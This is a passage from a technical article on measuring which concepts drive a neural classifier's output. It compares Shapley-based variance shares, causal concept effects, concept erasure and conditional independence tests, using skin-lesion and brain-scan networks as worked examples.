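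The same thing happens with imperfect correlation. If the skin classifier's score is 2 × marking, a photograph with both concepts scores 4. The interventional version gives the marking 4 and the ruler 0. The conditional version gives the marking 3 and the ruler 1, because a marking is more likely when a ruler is present.

Janzing and colleagues argue that a model's inputs cause its output, however the corresponding things in the world are related, so one can ask what happens when one input takes a new value and the others keep their usual distribution. They also tested both versions of the Shapley value on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone recordings of human movement. The interventional version had smaller errors. This result was almost guaranteed, because they defined the correct credit as the input's coefficient times the difference between the input and its average. For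 a linear model, that is the interventional Shapley value, so its only errors came from estimation.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, think the choice between interventional and conditional credit depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using survey data on 25,535 people. They then computed the credit for body mass index, which the model did not use. Body mass index got no credit under the interventional version but some under the conditional version, where including it also lowered the credit of the other features, although the model had not changed. Chen and colleagues see a use for this, because a model that never receives a sensitive attribute may still depend on it through correlated features. But the credit shows only that the attribute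 is informative about the output, and they concede that a simple correlation analysis could also find such proxies.

Each of their other two tests favours one version. For a model of loan defaults, they ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. Again, this almost follows from the definition, since in such a model the interventional value is the change in the log-odds of default when a feature moves to its average.

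The other test used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of those genes. The model was a lasso, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by interventional values, because conditional values give credit to informative genes that the lasso had dropped. This credit is useful to a biologist studying the disease, but it would be a false positive for someone auditing the lasso. The researchers got a similar benefit from interventional values by switching to a model that spreads weight over correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

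The interventional version therefore has the better case when the question is whether a network uses a concept, but it is harder to apply to images than these examples suggest. A programmer can replace a number such as body mass index before it reaches the model. A skin classifier has no separate input for "ruler", so the auditor has to change pixels or activations and hope that nothing else changes with them.

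### Shares of variance for non-linear functions

Engineers who study computer simulations use Sobol' indices to divide up an output's variance. An input's first-order index is the fraction of the variance that it explains alone, and its total index is the fraction that remains unexplained when all the other inputs are known. These indices extend importance alone and importance last from weighted sums to any function. When the inputs are independent, the gap between an input's two indices measures its interactions with the other inputs. When the network that requires both a marking and a ruler runs on the images where the two are uncorrelated, each concept explains 17% of the variance alone and their interaction explains 67%. Each concept's total index is 83%.

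This interpretation fails when the inputs are dependent. For the score 2 × marking + ruler, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two inputs, the marking's first-order index is 89% and its total index is 43%. With independent inputs, the total index is never smaller than the first-order index.

*On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) reviews attempts to generalise the underlying decomposition. The generalisations can give an input negative importance, which ranks it below an input that the function doesn't use and that therefore has an importance of zero. They also fail when some combinations of inputs never occur. For example, two mutually exclusive diagnoses can be (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 0) but never (1, 1), so the second cannot vary when the first is fixed at 1.

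Owen and Prieur recommend Shapley effects, which average the extra variance an input explains over all orders of adding the inputs. For a weighted sum of normally distributed inputs, Shapley effects are the same as LMG. For other functions, they use the best possible prediction from the known inputs instead of the best linear one. They are never negative, add up to the total variance and still work when some combinations of inputs are impossible. When inputs are independent, Shapley effects split each interaction equally among the inputs involved, so the marking and the ruler each get 50% of the credit in the network that requires both.

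Shapley effects do not measure how much the output moves when someone changes an input. Owen and Prieur consider the function 10⁶x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is always 10⁶x₂. Changing x₁ alone by one of its standard deviations moves the output a trillion times as far as changing x₂ alone by one of its own. Yet the two inputs have equal Shapley effects, because either one determines the output. Owen and Prieur find this reasonable, and it is reasonable for predicting the output. But an auditor who can change the inputs separately would want to know how much more the output responds to x₁.

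An unused input also gets credit, as it does under LMG. Researchers call this "Shapley's joke", according to *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues, 2022). It matters to engineers who want to find inputs they can safely fix at a constant value. The paper's alternative extends PMVD to non-linear functions and gives an unused input zero credit. The paper also quotes Shapley's description of his value as an assessment based on "either ignorance or disregard of the social organization of the players". In an audit, the causal relations among the concepts correspond to that organisation, and weighting all orders equally ignores them.

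The same approach works for decisions. Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss (2021), in *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis*, distinguish the inputs that influence a river's water level from those that influence whether it floods. They divide the variance of a variable that is 1 when the output passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. For the skin classifier's diagnosis, this gives nearly the same shares as the Kullback–Leibler R². The shares are 50% each at a threshold of 0, and the ruler's share is 12.5% instead of 11% at a threshold of 2.

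CRAFT is one of several concept methods that use Sobol' indices within a network. It finds recurring patterns in a layer's activations and treats each as a concept. It then multiplies the strengths of the patterns by independent random numbers, rebuilds the activations and calculates how much of the output's variance comes from each pattern. Sobol' indices need independent inputs, and the random numbers are independent even if the patterns are strongly correlated in real images. The result describes how the network responds to these changes, so CRAFT is an interventional method. It shares the main weakness of such methods, which is that the rebuilt activations may be unlike any that a real image produces.

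### Comparing pairs that differ in one concept

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a concept C on a network f as

CaCE = average of f(image) with C set to 1 − average of f(image) with C set to 0.

To show why this is needed, they trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In the training images, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. The network still learned to ignore colour, and recolouring the bars did not change its predictions. The CaCE of colour was therefore zero, but its TCAV score was 1.0, the maximum.

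The definition assumes that one concept can change while all the others stay the same, so it gives the direct effect. In the running example, adding a marking raises the score by 5, and CaCE would be 5 even if doctors who mark the skin then also lay down a ruler. CaCE is an average, so like a regression coefficient, it can be zero when a ruler raises some scores and lowers others.

Goyal and colleagues could change the colour of drawn bars directly. For photographs, they propose a generative model that produces pairs of images with and without the concept. This brings the correlation back, because the generator learns from the same photographs. They warn that a generator adding a bicycle may also add a car if the two usually appear together. They expect generated pairs to reduce this confounding but not remove it.

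People can do the editing instead, at least for text. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews so that only one aspect changed, either the food, the service, the ambiance or the noise. A crowdworker might change "excellent lobster" to "terrible lobster", or remove the mention of lobster. The result was 15,089 texts. Five people labelled each text for every aspect and rated it from one to five stars. The change in a model's output between a review and its rewritten version is the true effect of the edited aspect for that review, so effects of opposite sign can't cancel as they do in CaCE.

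Abraham and colleagues used these effects to test six explanation methods, including TCAV, a method based on Shapley values and the simple difference in average output between reviews with and without a concept. Most could not beat a baseline that finds another real review with the desired combination of aspects and compares the model's outputs for the two. The baseline's success makes sense because it matches on all four aspects, which holds the three that aren't being changed roughly fixed. Only two of the six methods, one of them a regression on all the labels together, included any adjustment for those other aspects. Medical auditors could build the same baseline from a labelled collection of photographs, if it contains images with the combinations they need.

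### Erasing a concept from a representation

Auditors who can't edit the image sometimes delete the concept from a layer and measure how the network's output changes. A widely used method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear classifier to detect the concept, removes the direction the classifier used, and repeats this until no linear classifier does better than chance. When concepts are correlated, this can also remove information about the others, because they help predict the deleted concept. The change in output then can't be credited to the deleted concept alone.

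Suppose a layer holds the marking and the ruler as two separate numbers with a correlation of 0.5, and the auditor wants to erase the ruler. The first classifier uses only the ruler's number, and the method removes it. But the marking still predicts the ruler, so the next classifier uses the marking, and the method removes that too. With both numbers removed, the score becomes constant even if the network never used rulers.

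A gentler method would subtract from each number only what the ruler predicts. The marking's number becomes marking − 0.5 × ruler, which no longer correlates with the ruler. The table compares both methods with simply replacing the ruler's number by its average:

| What the auditor does to the layer | Variance of 2 × marking | Variance of 2 × marking + ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 7 |
| Replaces the ruler's number by its average | 4 | 4 |
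| Subtracts what the ruler predicts | 3 | 3 |
| Projects repeatedly | 0 | 0 |

The gentler erasure still removes a quarter of the variance for the network that ignores rulers, and 4 of the 7 units of variance for the other network. In both cases, this is exactly the variance the ruler explains alone. Erasing all linear information about a concept therefore measures an association, even though the procedure looks like an experiment. Replacing the ruler's number gives the right answer for the unused ruler, but it requires knowing where the network stores the ruler, and rulers can still be predicted from the markings in the layer. No method can remove all linear information about the ruler and keep the marking intact, because the marking is linearly correlated with the ruler.

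CausaLM, one of the methods tested on the restaurant reviews, addresses this by retraining the language model to forget one concept while preserving others that the auditor names as possible confounders. This can reduce the damage to the named concepts, but it doesn't protect any others, and the retrained model may differ from the original in other ways.

Deletion can still reveal influence that overlap does not. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied five language models answering questions from four datasets, first directly and then after writing out their reasoning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. They then deleted the features that were active both times and measured how far the probability of the direct answer fell. Cases with above-median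 overlap between the two sets of active features were only 8% more likely than cases in general to show an above-median fall, so overlap was a poor guide to influence.

Deleting the same number of randomly chosen unshared features had almost no effect, even when the researchers matched the size of the change to the activations. Deleting the most strongly active features, shared or not, had a slightly larger effect than deleting the shared ones. The experiment supports the claim that the shared features matter as a group, but it doesn't divide the influence among them. If they are correlated, deleting them one at a time would have the same problem as deleting the ruler.

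### Building a causal model of the concepts

In *DiConStruct*, Moreira, Bono and colleagues (2024) try to include the relations among concepts explicitly. They train a second model to imitate the network's output using a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. This model predicts each concept from its causes in the graph and a separate term for outside influences, then predicts the network's output from the concepts. The auditor can set a concept in this model to "present" or "absent" and see the change in the predicted output.

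They tested it on a network that recognises warblers in bird photographs and on models that detect fraudulent purchases. Fidelity, which is 100% minus the average absolute error in the imitated output, reached 98.8% for the birds and 99.3% for a fraud network. But the versions with these scores receive the network's own output as an input, so close imitation is weak evidence that the concepts explain that output. Versions without that input reached 94.3% and 96.6%. Even those figures somewhat overstate the method's success, because only 12.6% of the bird photographs show warblers. If the network were nearly always certain and correct, an imitator that always answered "no warbler" would have a fidelity of about 87%.

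The graph is the larger source of uncertainty. Moreira and colleagues got theirs from algorithms that infer causal structure from data, and also tried a graph with no arrows between concepts. In the running example, a graph with an arrow from markings to rulers fits the images as well as one with the arrow reversed, but the two give different total effects. The method also assumes that the list of concepts is complete. The researchers call their results total effects, but the steps they describe leave the other concepts' predictions unchanged. In the running example, this would give the marking's direct effect of 2 instead of its total effect of 2.5.

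### Inputs unlike anything the network has met

Interventional methods have to evaluate networks on combinations of features that may never occur. Replacing one feature at a time can produce what Chen and colleagues, summarising other critics, call "impossible data points", such as a patient with a high body mass index and a tiny waist. Training does little to ensure that a network's outputs are sensible for such inputs. If every training image with a marking also showed a ruler, the effect of removing only the ruler depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

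In their 2026 conference paper *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja object to deleting concepts from images, activations or a network's weights. Setting a concept to zero may not remove all of it and may disturb other concepts, and the result may be very different from any real example. They also cite earlier work in which researchers altered a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs so that explanations no longer revealed its dependence on an undesirable feature. Someone can therefore deliberately deceive an audit that relies on such inputs.

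Activations rebuilt from concepts can fall outside the range of real ones even before any concept is deleted. In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the last-layer activations of three image networks from concepts found by three methods, with relative errors of 54% to 84%. They also measured how far the rebuilt activations lay from the nearest real ones. The method that reconstructed activations most accurately also produced the ones farthest from real activations, partly because it can produce negative values where the network never does.

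Kumar and Ahuja test concepts' reported importances without deleting any concepts. They multiply each concept's strength in an image by its reported importance, add up the results for each class and compare these totals with the network's real output. On a network that sorts photographs into about a hundred kinds of object, the best of seven methods, a sparse autoencoder, put 19.5% of the probability on the wrong classes. Another method picked the same top class as the network 99.4% of the time but misplaced 42.6% of the probability. Agreement on the top class is too easy a test, since an explanation with correct concepts and random importances passed it 97.5% of the time.

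This test detects importances that do not add up to the network's behaviour. It can't show which of two correlated concepts the network uses, because an explanation based on the wrong one may reproduce the output almost perfectly on real images. It also covers only the last layer. Giving up on intervention therefore has drawbacks. The other obvious remedy is the conditional version, which fills in missing features only with values that fit the rest, but it gives credit to concepts the network doesn't use.

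Other replies keep the intervention but make it more realistic. Moreira and colleagues set a concept to the 5th or 95th percentile of its values in the training data instead of to an extreme. Each concept stays within its usual range, but the combination of concepts may still be unusual. The rewritten restaurant reviews and the lesions photographed with and without ink are more realistic still, because a person produced an example that could have occurred anyway. Chen and colleagues suggest describing the data by independent underlying factors, which could vary separately without creating impossible cases. Finding such factors is an unsolved problem for most images.

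The objection matters less if the network could be given images like the edited one in use. Photographs with a ruler and no marking may be rare in one hospital and routine in another, so it is useful to know how the network responds to them, even if training never determined that response. But no clinic will produce a photograph with a grey rectangle in place of the ruler, and if the score changes on such an image, the network may be responding to the rectangle rather than to the ruler's removal.

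## Testing whether a concept matters once the others are known

An auditor who can't edit photographs convincingly, and doesn't want to choose a rule for dividing credit, can use existing images to answer a narrower question, whether the network's score still depends on a concept once the others are known. The answer is yes or no, so the auditor doesn't have to divide the mixed term. Suppose the score is 2 × marking. Photographs with a ruler have higher scores on average, but among photographs with a marking, those with a ruler score no higher than the rest. The score and the ruler are then conditionally independent given the marking. If the score is instead 2 × marking + 1 × ruler, the ruler still raises the score among marked photographs, so conditional independence fails.

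This is the condition under which the axiom of Reyero Lobo and colleagues gives a concept zero importance. They chose it partly so that importance measures could use the statistical guarantees of tests for conditional independence. When no dependence exists, a test at the 5% level should report one at most 5% of the time. The test's power is the probability that it detects a dependence when one exists.

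### Correlating the residuals

Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, propose a test with four steps:

1. Predict the concept from the other concepts, using any regression method, and subtract the prediction from the actual value in each image. The difference is the concept's residual.
2. Predict the score from the other concepts in the same way to get the score's residual.
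3. Multiply the two residuals for each image.
4. Calculate T = √n × (average of the products) / (standard deviation of the products), where n is the number of images.

If the concept adds nothing and the regressions are accurate, T is roughly normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so it falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 about 5% of the time.

Real scores also depend on influences outside the listed concepts, so let the score be 2 × marking + 1 × ruler + other influences, with the last term having a variance of 1. In the 1,000 images with a correlation of 0.5, the marking again best predicts the ruler as 0.5 × marking and the score as 2.5 × marking. Both residuals contain ruler − 0.5 × marking, so their product averages 0.75 and T is about 14. If the network ignored rulers, the score's residual would contain only the other influences, and the products would average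 about zero.

T grows with the number of images, so it does not measure importance. If the ruler's coefficient were 0.1, the ruler would explain only 0.14% of the score's variance beyond what the marking explains. T would still be about 2.7 with 1,000 images, which is significant, and about 8.5 with 10,000.

The test can also miss a large effect. Suppose a ruler raises the score by 3 in photographs with a marking and lowers it by 2 in photographs without one. In these 1,000 images, the positive and negative products cancel exactly, so the test has no power to detect this effect, even though adding a ruler always changes the score.

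Testing for any kind of relation between the residuals would catch this case but cause false positives elsewhere. If a concept and the score both vary more among older patients, for unrelated reasons, their residuals tend to be far from zero in the same patients. The residuals are then dependent without being correlated, even though the concept adds nothing once age is known.

False positives also arise when both regressions make the same mistake. If neither captures a curved effect of age, some of that effect stays in both residuals and makes them correlated. The resulting bias is a product of the two regressions' errors, so neither has to be very accurate. Under mild conditions, each one's mean squared error only has to shrink faster than 1/√n.

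### Why no test works in every case

Shah and Peters also prove that some assumption of this kind is necessary. If a test keeps false positives to 5% in every possible case of conditional independence given a continuous variable, such as age, then its chance of detecting any real dependence is at most 5%, no better than reporting a dependence at random 5% of the time.

The proof works by hiding one variable inside another. Suppose a network uses rulers, and the auditor knows every patient's exact age. Suppose we then change the tenth decimal place of each age to 1 if the photograph shows a ruler and to 0 if it doesn't. Anyone who knows the full age now also knows whether there is a ruler, so the ruler adds no information. But the data have hardly changed, so a test that detected the original dependence will normally report it again, this time as a false positive. If the test is sensitive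 enough to detect the change, we can use a later decimal place instead.

The theorem does not apply if the known concepts take only a few values. If markings are the only known concept, the auditor can run an ordinary test among the 200 marked photographs and another among the 800 unmarked ones. Splitting the data this way soon becomes impractical as concepts are added, since 30 yes-or-no concepts have over a billion combinations and most would never appear in the data. The theorem also does not apply if the auditor knows how the concept being tested is distributed given the others.

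Clinics do not encode the presence of a ruler in the decimals of a patient's age. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing in Practice* (2025) points out that this kind of hiding does not seem to explain why popular tests often fail on real problems. Simnacher, Xu and colleagues (2024) found more ordinary failures in the simulations for *Deep Nonparametric Conditional Independence Tests for Images*. Their method uses a trained network to turn each image into a short list of features, then tests whether the features are related to another variable given a set of confounders. They took real brain scans and confounders from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and generated an artificial outcome, so they knew when a relation existed.

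None of the five tests compared was best in every case. A test that adjusted for confounders only linearly gave too many false positives with more than about 1,500 scans when the true relations were curved. More data made this worse because the error from ignoring the curve stayed the same while the sampling error shrank. A faster kernel-based test, which can capture curved relations, gave too many false positives with 1,100 scans or fewer. A test based on similar participants controlled false positives, but it took about 37 minutes per run with 1,100 scans and detected almost nothing with one set of features.

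An auditor could apply these tests to a network's hidden layer instead of the image features. But as with probes, a positive result would not show that the network uses the information detected, so a test on the final score is more relevant.

### Testing by betting

Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, test concepts by placing imaginary bets, one image at a time. For each image, they create a decoy by replacing the concept's value with a random one that fits the other concepts. For a photograph with a marking, the decoy would show a ruler with probability 60%. They then bet that a formula fitted to earlier images will tell the real combination of score and concepts from the decoy. The auditor's wealth starts at 1 and changes with every bet:

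new wealth = old wealth × (1 + fraction bet × payoff),

where the payoff lies between −1 and 1. If the score doesn't depend on the concept given the others, real images and decoys are statistically indistinguishable and the bets are fair. The chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, so reaching 20 counts as a significant result. Testing many concepts requires a stricter threshold. With 20 concepts, the first to succeed must reach 400.

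Teneggi and Sulam rank concepts by how few images the test needs to reach the threshold. They argue that p-values can't provide such a ranking because p-values don't measure the size of an effect. But the number of images also depends on how much the concept varies once the others are known, so a heavily used concept with a close correlate can rank below a lightly used concept without one. The ranking therefore measures how easy a concept's influence is to detect rather than its share of credit.

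One check of the method used a network that counts coloured digits in a picture. The number of blue zeros influenced the number of green fives, which in turn influenced the number of red threes. The network's count of red threes was therefore related to the number of blue zeros, but this relation disappeared once the other digits were known. The test kept false positives for blue zeros within the 5% limit. With only 100 images, however, it ranked blue twos, which were unrelated to red threes, above green fives. A version of the test limited to linear differences almost never detected anything.

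For the digits, Teneggi and Sulam knew the exact probabilities needed to create the decoys. For real photographs they had to estimate them, and the 5% guarantee then depends on how good the estimates are.

### Binge drinking

Rane and colleagues ran further tests to check two audits of brain-scan networks. One network predicted whether UK Biobank participants had reported binge drinking at least weekly or never. The researchers wanted to know whether brain scans could predict binge drinking in middle-aged and older people, as earlier research had found they could in adolescents. The network was right 60.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

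The ICON method attributed about 40% of the variance in the network's score to sex, and drinking explained essentially no additional variance. A probe also ranked sex highly, but it gave credit to drinking, body mass index and a history of addiction as well, so its results did not establish whether the network had learned anything about drinking.

Sex and binge drinking had a correlation of 0.23 in this sample. If both are split about evenly, predicting binge drinking from sex alone would be about 61.5% accurate. The network could therefore have reached its 60.0% accuracy by recognising only sex. A network with a different architecture reached 61.2%, and ICON attributed about 46% of its score to sex.

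As a check, Rane and colleagues trained another network on about 6,000 participants chosen so that sex and drinking were uncorrelated. Its accuracy was 53.3%, so about two thirds of the original network's advantage over guessing disappeared. This supports ICON's account, but it only shows how well a newly trained network can do when sex doesn't help predict drinking. The original network could still have learned signs of drinking that the new one missed. Testing the original separately on men and on women would be more direct.

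ICON's result for drinking comes close to such a test, because it concerns the original network and shows that the score hardly differed between drinkers and non-drinkers of the same sex. But it can't rule out a weak signal. The retrained network's accuracy of 53.3% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.07 between the diagnosis and the truth, or 0.4% of the variance, which would barely show in ICON's results. That accuracy is also only weak evidence that the retrained network learned anything about drinking, because its standard error, with about 1,200 test participants, is about 1.4 percentage points.

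### Brain age

The other network estimated people's ages from their scans, with an average error of 2.89 years. Researchers hope the brain-age gap, the difference between the estimate and the person's actual age, will reveal diseases that speed up brain aging. The gap would be less useful if it reflected scanner settings or social circumstances.

ICON credited 77% of the variance to age and less than 1% to the other concepts together, leaving about 22% unexplained. The list of 30 concepts therefore captured almost none of the variation in the estimates that age does not explain, which is the part researchers want to use. The probe's results differed, ranking employment status, sex and reaction time highest after age.

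Rane and colleagues took the top five concepts from each method, eight distinct concepts in all, and checked them in two ways. The probe scores below measure how well the estimated age predicts each concept, not shares of variance.

| Concept | ICON share (rank) | Probe score (rank) | Change in error after resampling | Conditional test, p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan date | 0.4% (1) | 0.001 | not possible | below 0.001 |
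| Reaction time | 0.1% (2) | 0.082 (3) | +0.010 years | below 0.001 |
| Frequency of drinking | 0.1% (3) | 0.007 | −0.031 years | below 0.001 |
| Scanner table position | 0.1% (4) | 0.000 | −0.069 years | 0.48 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.1% (5) | 0.072 (5) | +0.038 years | 0.0065 |
| Household income | 0.0% | 0.072 (4) | +0.024 years | 0.011 |
| Sex | 0.0% | 0.108 (2) | −0.002 years | 0.44 |
| Employment status | 0.0% | 0.360 (1) | not possible | 0.15 |

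For matched resampling, the researchers drew two groups of participants with the same age distribution. In one group, they balanced the concept within every two-year age band so that it no longer correlated with age. In the other, they kept the natural correlation. A network that used the concept as a clue to age should make larger errors in the balanced group. None of the six differences in error they could measure was significant, and the largest was 0.069 years, or about 25 days.

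Resampling has the advantage of keeping the same network and using real scans. But it was impossible for employment status because the youngest age bands had no retired people, and a similar gap ruled it out for scan date. Employment status and scan date were the top concepts of the probe and of ICON, so the check could not be used on the most important cases.

The test is also insensitive to small effects. If losing the concept's correlation with age added a random error with a standard deviation of half a year to every estimate, the average error would rise by only about 0.03 years. The test would also miss a concept that shifts the estimates without being correlated with age, because resampling changes only that correlation.

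Rane and colleagues used the generalised covariance measure to test whether the estimate depended on each concept given age and the other seven, using the 3,738 participants who had labels for all eight. They trained five versions of the network and counted a concept as significant only if its largest p-value across the five was below 0.05/8, or 0.00625. The three significant concepts were the three that ICON ranked highest after age. None of the concepts that only the probe had ranked highly was significant.

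This supports ICON over the probe, but ICON's agreement with the test is weaker evidence than it seems. After age, ICON credits a concept only with what it adds to the stronger ones, which is close to what the test measures, and both used the same network's estimates for many of the same people. The probe was bound to rank employment status highly, since retired people are older. The cut-off also exaggerates the difference between the concepts that passed and those that failed. Blood pressure narrowly missed it, with a p-value of 0.0065, while scanner table position, which ICON ranked higher, missed it by a wide margin.

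A concept can have a significant result without being a shortcut. Reaction time and drinking frequency each had a share of 0.1%, and either could be related to real brain changes, which the brain-age gap is supposed to detect. Scan date is harder to explain that way, but its share was only 0.4%.

A non-significant result also doesn't mean that the network ignores the concept. Employment status had a p-value of 0.15, but age largely determines whether people have retired, so little variation in employment remains once age is known. This problem can be severe for the skin classifier. In the dataset of 250 images with a correlation of 0.95, the four images that show only one concept provide nearly all the evidence. T therefore can't rise much above 2, the square root of four, however strongly the network relies on rulers. An auditor who tests eight concepts at Rane and colleagues' threshold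 needs a T of about 2.7, so the test could not detect that reliance.

The t-test from an ordinary regression would usually detect it, because that test assumes the unexplained variation is equally large in every image. The generalised covariance measure avoids this assumption but is somewhat less powerful. Whichever test the auditor uses, a confidence interval for the concept's coefficient is more informative than a p-value alone. A narrow interval around zero is evidence that the concept has little effect, while a wide one means the images don't provide enough evidence to tell.

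## How shares change with the sample, the concept list and the trained network

Shares of credit need confidence intervals too, because an auditor who labelled another 250 photographs from the same clinic would get somewhat different percentages. Shares also change when the auditor adds a concept to the list or labels one carelessly, and when the developer retrains the network. Some of these changes come from errors in the audit, while others reflect real differences between networks or between collections of images.

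### The sample of images

The variance inflation factor extends the earlier formula for standard errors to any number of concepts. It is 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the fraction of a concept's own variance that the other concepts explain, and its square root multiplies the coefficient's standard error. With two concepts, this R² is their squared correlation:

| Correlation | Variance inflation factor | Standard error multiplied by |
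|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 7.1 |

Offsetting a correlation of 0.99 therefore takes about 50 times as many images. With more than two concepts, the factor can be high even if no pair is strongly correlated. In the earlier example, c₃ has a correlation of 0.7 with each of two uncorrelated concepts. Together, those two explain 98% of its variance, so its factor is also 50.

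Shares can vary between samples even when the coefficients have no sampling error. The auditor knows both coefficients of the classifier with score = 2 × marking + 1 × ruler, but every sample of images has a slightly different correlation and different numbers of markings and rulers. If the clinic's photographs have the same proportions as the dataset with correlation 0.5, the marking's LMG share will fall within about 4.5 percentage points of 66% in 95% of samples of 250 images. With 1,000 images, the margin is about 2.3 points. Switching from LMG to PMVD moves the share by 14 points, so the choice of rule affects the share more than the choice of sample does here.

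Shares can also be stable when the coefficients are not. At a correlation of 0.99, LMG gives each of two concepts about half the credit, whether the network uses both with positive weights or uses only one. A narrow interval around 50% is therefore not evidence that the network uses both concepts.

The bootstrap is a common way to get an interval. The auditor draws images at random from the dataset, with replacement, to make a new sample as large as the original, then recalculates the share. The auditor repeats this many times and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results. These intervals tend to be too narrow. Grömping mentions simulations in which bootstrap intervals for LMG failed to contain the true share up to about twice as often as they should, or up to about 10% of the time for a 95% interval.

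*Shapley value confidence intervals for attributing variance explained* (Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, 2020) derives a formula for the interval and compares it with the bootstrap in simulations with three predictors. With ten or more observations, the formula's intervals contained the true share more than 85% of the time in every setting. In samples of 50 or fewer, they usually did better than the bootstrap, but the bootstrap did better in some larger samples. The formula assumes roughly elliptical data, such as normally distributed variables, so it may work less well for concepts that are either present or absent.

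When the predictors were unrelated to the response and to one another, the true shares were zero, but the bootstrap intervals contained zero in practically none of the simulated datasets. An LMG share averages increases in R², which are never negative and in a random sample are almost never exactly zero. Every resample therefore gives a share above zero, so the lower end of the interval is above zero too. An auditor can't conclude that a concept matters just because its bootstrap interval excludes zero.

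Even a perfect interval applies only to images from the same source. Fryer and colleagues also divided the variance in Melbourne house prices among six features, using sales from February and March of 2019 and 2020. Far from the city centre, the features together explained 37% of the variance in both years, but the part due to distance from the centre rose from 3% (interval 2% to 5%) to 10% (6% to 12%). This looks like a real change in the market. Similarly, an auditor who moves to another hospital may get different shares for the same network without making a mistake.

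### Listing the same concept twice

Suppose an auditor lists both "ruler present" and "measuring scale visible", and the two labels always agree. The network and the images are the same as before, but the LMG shares change. The marking adds 6.25 to the explained variance if it enters before both ruler concepts and 3 otherwise. It now comes first in only a third of the orders instead of half, so its amount is

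⅓ × 6.25 + ⅔ × 3 = 4.08,

or 58% of 7, down from 66%. Further duplicates lower it towards 43%, which is its importance last.

| Ruler concepts on the list | Marking | All ruler concepts together | Each ruler concept | Each ruler concept, importance last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 34% | 34% | 11% |
| 2 | 58% | 42% | 21% | 0% |
| 3 | 54% | 46% | 15% | 0% |
| 10 | 47% | 53% | 5% | 0% |

Adding a duplicate ruler concept raises the combined share of the ruler concepts but lowers the share of each one, so an auditor who looks only at the top of the list may overlook them. The last column shows a more serious problem. As with the nine diagnoses earlier, a test of whether a concept matters given all the others would find no effect for either ruler concept, even though the network uses rulers.

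ICON's shares avoid the first problem but not the second. The marking still enters first and gets 89% of the score, one ruler concept gets 11%, and the other gets nothing.

### Grouping related concepts

One remedy is to treat the ruler concepts as a group and use the Owen value, a version of the Shapley value that averages only over orders in which the members of each group enter consecutively. The marking then enters either before both ruler concepts or after both, and its share is 66% again. The ruler concepts split the remaining 34% equally. Adding more duplicates to the group does not change the marking's share.

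The auditor has to decide which concepts to group, which is harder when they are related but not identical. Suppose a network gives equal weight to markings, rulers and colour stickers, and each pair has a correlation of 0.5. Without groups, each concept gets a third of the credit. If the auditor groups rulers and stickers as "measuring aids", the share for markings rises to 39% and the other two fall to 31% each. Both concept lists describe the same network, and the data give no reason to prefer either.

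*Aggregation strategies to improve XAI for geoscience models* (XAI stands for explainable AI) reports the same difficulty in a network that predicts coastal fog from gridded weather data. The explanations were highly sensitive to how the researchers grouped the grid cells, and relying on a single grouping was misleading. They recommend comparing several groupings, which is good advice for concept audits too. An auditor who finds that the groupings disagree must still decide which one suits the question. Grouping concepts by what a hospital could change, such as putting everything a doctor places on the skin in one group, at least gives the group's share a practical meaning.

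### Missing concepts

Rulers get credit for markings that are not on the list. In the running example, this doubles the ruler's coefficient to 2. More images won't correct it, because the estimate approaches the wrong number. Grömping defines the "true" coefficients as the values the estimates approach, and notes that they include any bias from omitted variables. A confidence interval for a share has the same limitation, since it measures uncertainty about the share for the concepts on the list.

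Missing concepts can also produce false positives for several concepts at once. Suppose the score is 2 × marking, the auditor has labels only for rulers and stickers, and every pair of the three concepts has a correlation of 0.5. Rulers and stickers each get a coefficient of 0.67 and half of the explained variance, though the network uses neither. The only sign of the error is that two thirds of the variance remains unexplained, which an audit would omit if it reported only shares of the explained variance.

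An omission can also hide a shortcut, as when rulers alone seemed unrelated to the score 2 × marking − ruler.

### Careless labels

Errors in the labels shift credit from badly measured concepts to their well-measured correlates. In the running example, suppose the ruler labels are perfect, but the person labelling markings misses them in 32 of the 200 images that have them and reports them in 32 images that don't. The marking labels are right for 93.6% of the 1,000 images, and their correlation with the true markings is 0.8.

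If these errors are random, the correlation between the marking labels and the rulers falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The share of the score's variance that the marking labels alone explain falls from 89% to 57%, the same share that the rulers alone explain. The two regression coefficients are also equal, so LMG, PMVD and the Hoffman–Pratt rule all give each concept 41% of the variance and leave 18% unexplained. An auditor would conclude that the network relies equally on both concepts, although one standard deviation of marking moves the score twice as far as one of ruler.

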